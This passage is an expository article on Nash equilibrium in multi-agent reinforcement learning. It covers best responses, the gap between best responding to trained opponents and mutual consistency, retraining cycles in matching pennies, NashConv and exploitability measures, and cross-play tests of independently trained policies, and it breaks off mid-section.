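# Mutually Consistent Policies and Nash Equilibrium in Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning

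## Games, policies, best responses and Nash equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that makes decisions, such as a poker program, a bidder in an automated market, or a self-driving car at a junction. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, so the field takes its main concepts from game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choice. The most important of these is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent could increase its reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

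An agent that trains against particular opponents may learn an excellent reply to them. But if agents learn their replies separately, those replies may not form a Nash equilibrium, because each agent may have trained against opponents it will never face.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) uses the term "non-cooperative" for games in which each participant acts independently and forms no coalitions. In a cooperative game, players can make agreements that an umpire enforces. Agents in a non-cooperative game may still share goals. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to get past safely, but their game is non-cooperative if each decides independently how to steer and nobody can hold either of them to a promise. Agents may even exchange messages, provided that sending a message is one of the available actions and binds no one.

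### Games and policies

The simplest model is the normal-form game, a single round in which all agents choose their actions at the same time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as a finite set of agents, a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, and a reward function Rᵢ that gives agent i's reward for every combination of actions. A two-agent game can be written as a single table.

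A policy πᵢ is a rule that gives agent i's action, possibly a random one, for each situation the agent can observe. Game theorists say "strategy". A normal-form game has only one situation, so there a policy is simply a list of probabilities, one for each action. A deterministic (or pure) policy puts all the probability on one action; a mixed policy spreads it. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) contains one policy for each agent, and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone's policy except agent i's. The expected return of agent i is its average reward under the joint policy:

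Uᵢ(π) = Σₐ π₁(a₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ) · Rᵢ(a)

The sum runs over all joint actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The probabilities multiply because the agents draw their actions independently.

Most tasks last longer than one move. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model that covers them, which many authors now call a Markov game. It adds a set of states, such as the positions on a board. In each state s all agents act, each collects a reward, and the game moves to a next state s′ with a probability T(s′ | s, a) that depends only on the current state and the joint action. A policy now gives action probabilities for every state, or for every history of states and actions. The return adds up rewards over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

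Uᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here E denotes the average over all the ways the game can unfold under π. In poker and many other games, the agents see only part of the state, so their policies must depend on what they have observed so far.

With returns in place, the central definitions are short. A best response for agent i is a policy that earns it the most when the other agents' policies stay fixed:

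BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

There may be many best responses to the same opponents, so BRᵢ is a set. A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the policies the others actually use. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π)

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium relaxes this by a margin ε > 0:

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) + ε

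The relaxed version matters because some equilibria involve irrational probabilities, which computers working with finite precision can only approximate. In the three-player poker game that Nash solved as an illustration, one of the betting probabilities is (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

A small ε does not, however, guarantee that the agents are near an exact equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues show this with a game in which agent 1 picks A or B and agent 2 picks C or D. The pair (A, C) gives each agent 100, (A, D) gives each 0, (B, C) gives agent 1 a payoff of 1 and agent 2 a payoff of 2, and (B, D) gives each 1. The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C). At (B, D), agent 1 would lose by switching and agent 2 would gain 1, so (B, D) is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1, even though each agent receives 99 less than at (A, C). Raising the payoffs at (A, C) to a million would not change this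 ε.

### Three games worked by hand

In matching pennies, each agent shows one side of a coin. Agent 1 wins if the sides match and agent 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In this table and the next two, agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and agent 1's reward comes first.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

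In every cell the loser would win by turning its coin over, so no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Nash showed that an equilibrium policy gives positive probability only to actions that do best against the others' policies, and this condition can be used to find a mixed equilibrium. The condition holds because the return of a mixed policy is a weighted average of its actions' returns, so any weight on a worse action lowers the average. An agent that mixes two actions in equilibrium must therefore earn the same return from both.

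Suppose agent 1 shows Heads with probability p. Agent 2 then earns 1 − p from Heads and p from Tails, and these are equal only when p = 1/2. Likewise, agent 1 earns the same from Heads and Tails only when agent 2 shows Heads with probability 1/2. An equilibrium cannot have one agent mixing while the other always shows the same side, because there is only one best response to a fixed side. The only equilibrium is for both agents to show each side half the time, and each then earns 1/2 on average. Against an opponent that does this, every policy is a best response, including "always Heads".

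The prisoner's dilemma takes less work to analyze. The rewards here come from Albrecht and colleagues and are negative because they represent years in prison.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 0 instead of −1. If the other defects, defecting earns −3 instead of −5. Defecting is better either way, so every best response defects with probability 1, and no mixed equilibrium exists. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and gives each agent −3, although mutual cooperation would give each −1. The agents would sign an enforceable contract to cooperate if they could, but the non-cooperative setting excludes such contracts.

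In battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Agent 1 prefers the opera and agent 2 the football.

| Battle of the sexes | Agent 2: Opera | Agent 2: Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both agents going to the opera is an equilibrium, because either agent would earn 0 by switching alone. Both going to the football is an equilibrium for the same reason. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If agent 1 chooses the opera with probability p, agent 2 earns p from the opera and 2(1 − p) from the football, which are equal at p = 2/3. If agent 2 chooses the opera with probability q, agent 1 earns 2q from the opera and 1 − q from the football, which are equal at q = 1/3. So each agent goes to its own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet with probability 4/9 and earn 2/3 each on average,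 less than the 1 that either gets at its less favoured deterministic equilibrium. Slightly oddly, the other agent's rewards determine an agent's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium, so agent 1's 2/3 depends only on agent 2's rewards.

In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents, whatever one gains the other loses. The rewards in matching pennies as written add up to 1, but subtracting 1/2 from every entry makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best response. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes.

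The division has large consequences for learning. In a two-agent zero-sum game, each agent gets the same return in every equilibrium, and an equilibrium policy maximizes an agent's return against the worst opponent it could face. Nash also pointed out that these equilibria are interchangeable, so if agent 1 takes its policy from one and agent 2 from another, the combination is again an equilibrium. The equilibria in battle of the sexes are not interchangeable. If agent 1 follows one equilibrium and goes to the opera while agent 2 follows another and goes to the football, both get nothing.

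A mixed policy can also be read in two ways. A trained program usually randomises literally, by computing probabilities and drawing an action from them. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) instead treats a player's mixed strategy as the other players' conjecture about what that player will do. On that reading, agent 2 in matching pennies may have firmly decided on Heads, and the probability of 1/2 represents agent 1's uncertainty about that decision. The equilibrium is then a property of the agents' beliefs. Each action that one agent thinks possible for the other must be a best response to what the other believes, but neither agent has to randomise. The equilibrium probabilities are calculated the same way on both readings.

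### How an agent learns a policy

Reinforcement learning finds a policy without anyone telling the agent which actions are right. As Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, explain, the name refers to the mechanism: actions that lead to satisfactory outcomes become more frequent. Q-learning, one of the classic methods, shows how this can work. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. Each time it acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just seen:

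Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets the step size. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case its estimates are wrong. Other methods skip the estimates and adjust the action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that turned out better than expected.

Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks slowly enough. That result assumes a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with a single agent and fixed rules. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this single-agent view "solipsistic", since other agents can only be part of the environment and so must behave in a fixed way.

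If they do behave in a fixed way, the assumption holds. Freeze the policies π₋ᵢ, and the other agents' moves become one more source of chance, like dice. In matching pennies against an opponent that shows Heads 60 per cent of the time, agent 1 in effect has two slot machines in front of it, one that pays out with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.4. It needs no theory of its opponent to learn which is better. The same holds in a stochastic game when the others' policies depend only on the current state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write down the condition that agent i's best achievable value then satisfies. With discounting it reads

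Vᵢ(s) = max over aᵢ of E[ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

where the average is over the others' actions, drawn from their frozen policies, and over the next state. This is the ordinary Bellman equation of single-agent reinforcement learning, and any method that solves single-agent problems will find a best response. Opponents that remember the past or hold hidden cards complicate the state, part of which the agent may then be unable to see, but the problem still has only one decision-maker in it.

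The reduction also gives a way to check a joint policy. For each agent, we hold the other agents' policies fixed, compute the agent's best response, and see whether it earns more than the agent's current policy. The sum of these gains is a measure called NashConv. The reduction holds only while the other agents' policies are fixed, because if they are learning too, the payoffs of the agent's actions shift while it is still estimating them.

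An agent whose opponents' policies are fixed faces a Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the agent never needs to randomise. In matching pennies, however, the only equilibrium requires both agents to randomise. A learner that always settles on a single best action can therefore find a best response to any fixed opponent in that game, but it can never find its equilibrium strategy.

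### Existence, and what it leaves open

Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed policies. His proof uses a map from joint policies to joint policies. For each agent, the map increases each action's probability by the amount the agent would gain by always playing that action instead, counting losses as zero, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the map leaves a joint policy unchanged, no agent can gain by switching, so that joint policy is an equilibrium. At least one such joint policy exists because the map is continuous, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every continuous map from the space of joint policies to itself has a fixed point. Later authors extended the existence result to stochastic games.

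The theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point, but the map fails as a learning procedure in matching pennies. Each round shifts the agents towards actions that would have paid better, yet repeated rounds move them away from the equilibrium. If agent 1 starts by playing Heads with probability 51 per cent and agent 2 with probability 50 per cent, then after two rounds the probabilities are about 50.7 and 49.0 per cent, which is farther from the equilibrium than the start. Close to the equilibrium, each further round multiplies the distance by about 1.12.

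Computing an equilibrium directly is also hard in general. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, does it efficiently for two-agent zero-sum normal-form games, but Chen and colleagues describe computing a Nash equilibrium in general-sum Markov games as intractable in general (technically, PPAD-hard). All such computations require a specification of the game, which agents in training mostly lack. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the standard assumption in the field is that an agent knows neither its own reward function nor those of the others, and has only the rewards and observations it receives while playing.

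## Why a best response to a trained opponent is not yet an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the policies the other agents actually use. A learning agent usually cannot see those policies, so it optimises against the opponents it met in training or against what it assumes about them. Agent i's belief, written bᵢ, is the policy it assumes for the others, or its probability distribution over such policies. The belief need not appear in the program. If an agent has trained only against one fixed opponent, its belief is in effect that opponent's policy. *Playing is believing* (Chang and Kaelbling, 2001) classifies multi-agent learners by the beliefs they can hold as well as by the strategies they can play.

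A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold for every agent i:

- Optimality: πᵢ is a best response to bᵢ.
- Mutual consistency: bᵢ = π₋ᵢ, so the policies the agent responds to are the ones the others use.

Replacing bᵢ with π₋ᵢ in the optimality condition gives the definition of equilibrium. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) splits the concept in the same way for human players, requiring that their choices be best responses to their beliefs and that their beliefs be correct.

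Either condition can fail while the other holds, and economists have modeled both failures. In the level-k model, a level-0 player acts at random or by some simple habit, and each higher-level player best responds to the level below. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) explains that this model keeps individual rationality but drops the requirement that beliefs be correct, whereas quantal response equilibrium keeps correct beliefs and allows errors in the response. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) relaxes both conditions in one model, with a separate parameter for each. Developers commonly build a level-k hierarchy when they train agents, by freezing each generation and training the next one against it.

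### What training delivers

Reinforcement learning is good at finding an optimal policy against frozen opponents, because that is a single-agent problem. Mutual consistency depends on how the other agents then respond, and training longer against frozen opponents does not change that.

Suppose a developer saves a copy of each agent, trains a new version of each against the saved copy of the other, and then deploys both new versions. Each agent now responds to a policy that is no longer in use. Training the agents in turns is a little better. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (2020) has one agent learn in each phase while the rest stay fixed, so any single-agent algorithm applies. The agent that learned last has a correct belief about the others' policies, but the others trained before it changed, so their beliefs about it may be out of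 date.

Separate training runs can fail even when every run ends in an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a game in which both agents receive the same payoff:

| Shared payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both agents choose A and another in which both choose B. If one run ends with both choosing A and another with both choosing B, an agent from the first run paired with an agent from the second earns −20, even though their interests are identical. Two-agent zero-sum games avoid this problem because their equilibria are interchangeable, but only if each run actually reached an equilibrium.

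The training returns give no warning, since they measure a pair of policies and not either policy alone. In a two-state zero-sum game that Garrido-Merchán works through, a fixed pair of policies earns agent 1 a return of 6.711. The most it can guarantee itself against an opponent that responds well is 4.737. The difference comes from the weakness of the opponent. (The next section covers ways of testing for this.)

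### The matching-pennies cycle

In matching pennies, agent 1 wins by matching and agent 2 by differing. Suppose both start by always showing Heads, then take turns retraining fully against the other's latest policy.

| Retraining | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Heads | Heads | Agent 1 |
| Agent 2 | Heads | Tails | Agent 2 |
| Agent 1 | Tails | Tails | Agent 1 |
| Agent 2 | Tails | Heads | Agent 2 |
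| Agent 1 | Heads | Heads | Agent 1 |

After four retrainings the agents are back where they started, and the cycle repeats for as long as training continues. Each retraining fully succeeds, raising the learner's return from 0 to 1. If both agents instead retrain simultaneously, each against the other's previous policy, they pass through the same four pairs in the same order. Each new policy would always win against the opponent's previous policy, but only one can win against the opponent's new policy, so one agent's predicted return is wrong in every round.

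Each agent's return averages 1/2 over a full cycle, the same as at equilibrium. A plot of average returns would therefore look flat, and Garrido-Merchán warns that a flat learning curve in a game like this is evidence of cycling rather than convergence. Each agent also shows Heads in half of the rounds. A later section describes methods that use this fact by averaging over earlier policies.

Collecting more data in each round of retraining does not turn a best response into an equilibrium. Meylahn and Janssen (2021) studied repeated two-action games between Q-learners that remember one round of play. They mapped which deterministic policies are best responses to which, and confirmed that a batch version of Q-learning follows these best-response moves in the limit of infinitely large batches. Better estimates therefore make such a learner follow the retraining steps more closely.

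Retraining does stop in some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where it ends once both agents have learned to defect. When agents retrain in turns and stop because neither can improve, the result is an equilibrium, since each policy is a best response to the other. Whether retraining stops can also depend on its timing. In battle of the sexes, suppose agent 1 starts at the opera and agent 2 at the football. If only agent 1 retrains, it joins agent 2 at the football, which is an equilibrium. If both retrain at once, they keep swapping places and earning nothing.

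### A small error is enough

The cycle above starts from deterministic policies, but agents that start at the equilibrium can also leave it. Suppose both agents in matching pennies show each side half the time. Agent 1 counts 501 Heads in 1,000 rounds and estimates that agent 2 shows Heads with probability 0.501. Under that estimate, Heads has an expected payoff of 0.501 and Tails 0.499, so agent 1's only best response is "always Heads".

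Agent 1 loses nothing by this, because Heads and Tails give it the same expected payoff against the true probability of 0.5. But agent 2's policy was a best response to an opponent that mixes evenly, which agent 1 no longer does. Agent 2 could now raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 1 by always showing Tails. Agent 1 responded optimally to an almost correct belief and thereby made agent 2's belief false, so best responding can itself destroy mutual consistency.

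Equilibria in deterministic policies are often more robust to small changes in belief than mixed equilibria. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) points out that such changes don't alter the best response when the best option is better than the second best by a clear margin. When both agents in battle of the sexes go to the opera, agent 1 has reason to stay as long as it believes agent 2 will be there with probability above 1/3, and agent 2 has reason to stay as long as it believes agent 1 will be there with probability above 2/3. Mixed equilibria never have this margin, because an agent mixes only between actions that give it the same expected payoff.

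Agents can also respond less sharply. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) uses a smooth best response, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's estimated return and σ sets the amount of smoothing. With σ = 0.1, agent 1 with a belief of 0.501 shows Heads with probability 0.505 instead of 1, and agent 2 could then gain only 0.005 by switching to Tails. However, a smooth response always gives some probability to inferior actions.

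### The sense in which consistency is necessary

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's policy would be a best response if the agent had correct beliefs about the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ. Equilibrium requires mutual consistency only in this hypothetical sense; the agents' actual beliefs may be wrong.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. Defection is best whatever the other agent does, so two agents that each expect cooperation will both defect, and mutual defection is an equilibrium although both beliefs are false. Goeree and Louis make the same point with a less symmetric game:

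| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Down** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

Down is better for the row player in both columns, and Right is better for the column player in both rows. The players therefore reach the unique equilibrium of Down and Right whatever they believe, even if their beliefs are incorrect and differ from each other.

A wrong belief about an opponent is harmless if the policy that is best against the expected opponent is also best against the actual one. So a training procedure that paired agents with the wrong opponents may still have produced an equilibrium, and the only way to tell is to check the resulting policies.

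Correct beliefs are not sufficient either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate, each knowing that the other will, have correct beliefs but are not in equilibrium, because neither is best responding. A less obvious failure can occur when several policies are tied as best responses. In matching pennies, an agent that correctly believes its opponent mixes evenly may choose "always Heads", which is a best response, but the resulting joint policy is not an equilibrium. Optimality and consistency must hold for the policies the agents end up with, and correct beliefs about their earlier policies do not guarantee that.

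### How much a wrong belief can cost

Beliefs learned from data are never exactly right, so it matters how far from equilibrium a given error can leave the agents. The usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If an agent believes that one of two outcomes has probability 0.501 and the true probability is 0.5, the distance is 0.001.

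Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that every agent's belief about the others' joint action is within distance d of the truth, and that every agent best responds to its belief. Then the joint policy is a 2d-Nash equilibrium. The proof needs one observation. If agent i keeps its own policy fixed, replacing the believed opponents by the real ones moves at most d of probability from some outcomes to others, and each outcome is worth between 0 and 1, so the agent's expected return changes by at most d. For any alternative policy πᵢ′ it follows that

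Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ′, bᵢ) + d ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, bᵢ) + d ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + 2d

The middle inequality holds because πᵢ is a best response to bᵢ, and the other two follow from the observation. No agent can gain more than 2d by switching.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved. If agent 1 in matching pennies believes that agent 2 shows Heads with probability 0.501 when the true probability is 0.401, then d is 0.1. Agent 1 shows Heads and earns 0.401, but Tails would have earned 0.599. The loss of 0.198 is just under 2d. With several independent opponents the errors can add up, so ten beliefs that are each off by 0.01 may put d as high as 0.1.

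An accurate estimate of the opponent's last policy does not by itself make d small, because d is the distance from each belief to the policies in use after every agent has responded. In the example with 501 Heads, agent 1's error was 0.001, but agent 2's error became 0.5 once agent 1 had switched. The bound for agent 2 is then 1, which is no restriction.

Errors also grow with the length of an episode. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent's beliefs about its opponents' policies are within d of the truth in every state. The chance that the real opponents have departed from the assumed ones by step t is at most t·d. A departure can change the state and therefore all later rewards, so over H steps the predicted return can be off by up to d(1 + 2 + … + H). A best response can lose up to twice that, or dH(H + 1). With d = 0.001 and 100 steps, the possible loss is 10.1 out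 of a maximum return of 100, while in a single-step game it is at most 0.002 out of 1. If the opponents' actions affected only the rewards and never the next state, the loss over 100 steps would be at most 0.2.

With discounting, the same argument gives 2d/(1 − γ)², and Wang and Wu's bound on the effect of wrong beliefs contains the same squared term. They use this bound to prove that smooth best responses to nearly correct beliefs form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in a stochastic game if the smoothing is weak enough. Half of the allowed ε covers the loss from smoothing, and the other half covers the loss from errors in belief. They also prove that such combinations of beliefs and policies always exist, given a fine enough set of possible beliefs. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) contains the corresponding result for one-shot games. The result for stochastic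 games requires accurate beliefs in every state, including states that an agent would reach only by changing its policy. This is a strong requirement because training may hardly ever visit those states.

### When every agent learns at once

So far, the opponents' policies have stayed fixed while an agent trained. In most multi-agent training, the agents learn at the same time, so each agent's environment is non-stationary, meaning that its rules change over time. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that an update by one agent changes another's best response, so the best action in the same observed state varies over time. Researchers call this the moving target problem.

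Garrido-Merchán lists three problems for a learner that ignores changes in its opponents' policies. The target values in Q-learning change as the estimates approach them. Many algorithms reuse stored experience that was generated against policies the opponents no longer follow. And the estimates average over a changing mixture of opponents, so they are not correct for any fixed game. Suppose agent 2 in matching pennies showed Heads for 900 rounds and has shown Tails for the last 100. Over all 1,000 rounds, Heads has given agent 1 an average payoff of 0.9, but it now gives 0.

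*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts responses to non-stationarity into five categories: ignore it, forget old data, respond to a particular class of opponents, learn models of the opponents, or reason about how the opponents themselves reason. Forgetting old data is the simplest real remedy, but estimates from a short window of recent data are current but noisy, while a longer window reduces the noise by including data from before the opponents changed.

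Possnig (2023), in *Learning to Best Reply*, proved that agents can manage this trade-off well enough to learn their current best response. Each agent in his model has an estimator, which predicts how well actions will do, and a policy, which it adjusts in shrinking steps. No agent knows the others' rewards or policies. In every period, each agent refits its estimator to a window of its most recent observations. The window must grow without limit so that the noise averages out. But the window's length multiplied by the step size at its start must shrink to zero, because that product limits how far the policies can have moved within the window.

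Step sizes of 1/t with a window of √t meet the condition. After a million periods, the window holds 1,000 observations and the product is about 0.001. A window covering half the history fails because the product stays at 1.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, the probability that an agent's estimator differs noticeably from the one suited to the current policies goes to zero. In the long run, each agent's estimates behave as if it knew the others' current policies and had sampled from them. The theorem doesn't restrict the type of game, which is unusual in this field, but it requires that every state stays reachable whatever the policies and that a single setting of the estimator fits best. It also excludes deep reinforcement learning, whose neural networks have more parameters than the theorem allows. It gives no rate of convergence, so a developer can't use it to work out how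 long to wait.

Possnig's result concerns the estimates, and he leaves the long-run behaviour of the policies to separate analysis. Accurate estimates alone do not make the policies converge. Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 show Heads in matching pennies. Suppose each agent knows the other's current policy exactly and adjusts its own slightly in the direction that raises its return. Agent 1 raises p whenever q is above 1/2, and agent 2 lowers q whenever p is above 1/2. In the limit of small steps, the point (p, q) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) states an older theorem by Borkar for learners whose estimates adapt much faster than their policies. Under that theorem, the policies approach a set that the dynamics never leave, which can be a circle like this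 one.

Garrido-Merchán traces much of the confusion in the area to two uses of the word "equilibrium". Game theorists use it for a condition that a joint policy may satisfy, whether or not agents reach it, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the place where an algorithm should end up. Hart and Mas-Colell showed the limits of that expectation in 2003 by proving that no learning rule of a certain kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. These rules are deterministic, run in continuous time, and depend only on the current policies and the agent's own payoffs, not on the other agents' payoffs. Garrido-Merchán attributes the result to a lack of information, since the agents together know enough to compute an equilibrium but no single agent does.

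Rules that use randomness can get around the theorem. In Wang and Wu's learning process, agents hold their policies fixed for a long period, and then some of them test statistically whether their beliefs fit what they observed. An agent whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random and responds to that. An agent whose belief passes usually keeps it but occasionally draws again, less often the better the agent is doing. As the random redraws and the testing errors become rare, the agents spend nearly all their time with mutually consistent beliefs, and therefore in approximate equilibria. The search is blind and may be slow, because even with two actions, ten states and probabilities recorded to the nearest hundredth, there are about 10²⁰ possible beliefs about a single opponent.

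## Testing whether trained policies are in equilibrium

Whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium depends only on the game and the policies. A tester can therefore ignore how the agents learned and what they believe, and compute NashConv, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to a best response:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) ]

No term in NashConv is negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy. The sum is therefore zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. If NashConv is 0.3, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.3, because no agent's gain can exceed the total.

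In matching pennies, suppose agent 1 shows Heads with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.7. The coins match with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so agent 1 earns 0.54 and agent 2 earns 0.46. Agent 1's best response is "always Heads", which earns 0.7, a gain of 0.16. Agent 2's best response is "always Tails", which earns 0.6, a gain of 0.14. NashConv is the sum of these two gains, 0.30.

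In a two-agent zero-sum game, the same total can also be divided between the two policies. Each agent earns 0.5 at the equilibrium of matching pennies. A best-responding opponent earns 0.7 against agent 2's policy, which is 0.2 more than at equilibrium, and 0.6 against agent 1's policy, which is 0.1 more. These excesses are the exploitabilities of the two policies, and they also add up to 0.30. Exploitability is useful because a developer can measure it for a single policy without choosing an opponent. The total can't be divided this way in general-sum games, because an agent may earn different amounts in different equilibria, so there is no fixed return to compare with.

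Papers define exploitability in slightly different ways. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the exploitability of a joint policy as NashConv divided by the number of agents, which gives 0.15 in the example. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for NashConv itself when there are two players. Published figures for the same policies can therefore differ by a factor of two.

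NashConv detects departures from equilibrium that average returns do not reveal. In the matching pennies retraining cycle, NashConv is 1 at every stage, the highest value possible in that game.

Exact best responses are hard to compute because finding them requires a pass through every situation that can arise. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that do this in under two minutes for five games with millions of situations each, including a version of the bluffing game liar's dice, and used them to compare learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. According to Timbers and colleagues, the computation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em (about 10¹⁶⁰) and Go (about 10¹⁷⁰) are far too large. Current practice also depends on the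 size of the game. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses exact exploitability for mid-sized games and head-to-head matches for large ones.

### Pairing policies that already exist

A head-to-head match is easy to run, but it measures a policy only against the opponent it faced. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm in Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. A near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 per game against it, while a best-responding opponent would have won 2.39, averaged over the two seats. By the second measure, the trained agent was slightly worse than one that acted at random.

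Lanctot and colleagues used matches for a different purpose, to find out how far agents had adapted to the particular partner they trained with. They ran the same training experiment several times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. Each run produced a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and entered the results in a matrix, with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2. Each entry is the two players' combined return, averaged over 100 episodes. The diagonal of this joint-policy correlation matrix holds the pairs that trained together, and the other entries hold pairs that had never met. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss is

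R₋ = (D − O) / D

The formula assumes that rewards are never negative. The agents were independent learners, each treating the other as part of its environment. In laser tag they moved around a grid, saw only what was near and mostly in front of them, and scored a point for each successful tag. In gathering they collected apples, and in pathfind each had to reach a destination.

| Game and map | Trained together (D) | Trained apart (O) | Loss |
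|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The averages for small3 actually give a loss of 60.7 per cent, so one of the published figures is wrong.) The loss was greater on larger maps, where the agents saw a smaller part of the map. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the loss did not appear in gathering and pathfind because the agents there did not need to coordinate. They also proposed a training method, described in a later section, that considerably reduces the laser-tag losses.

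These results show that the laser-tag policies depended heavily on the partner, but not that the pairs which trained together were out of equilibrium. Suppose four training runs in battle of the sexes end in exact equilibria, two with both agents at the opera and two with both at the football. Every diagonal entry is 3. Of the twelve off-diagonal entries, the four that pair agents who chose the same place are also 3, and the other eight are 0. The off-diagonal average is therefore 1 and the loss is 67 per cent, about the same as on the harder laser-tag maps, even though NashConv is zero in every run.

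A low loss doesn't prove that the policies are in equilibrium either. If every run of the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual cooperation, every entry of the matrix would be the same and the loss would be zero, yet each agent could gain by defecting. Combined returns can also hide a change in who wins. In matching pennies, for example, the two returns always add up to 1, so the loss is zero whatever the policies are.

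The matrix tests whether policies from different runs fit together. Testing whether each run reached an equilibrium requires measuring the gains from deviating within that run. Two-agent zero-sum games are a partial exception, provided that the matrix records one player's return instead of the sum. Their equilibria are interchangeable and all give that player the same return, so if the entries differ by more than chance, at least one run missed equilibrium. Equal entries don't show that the runs reached equilibrium, because two agents that always show Heads in matching pennies would produce them too.

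### Training an adversary

When an exact best response is out of reach, a tester can try to learn one. The tester freezes all the policies except agent i's and trains a new policy α for agent i with any single-agent method. The gain that the tester finds then satisfies

Uᵢ(α, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) ≤ max over πᵢ′ of Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)

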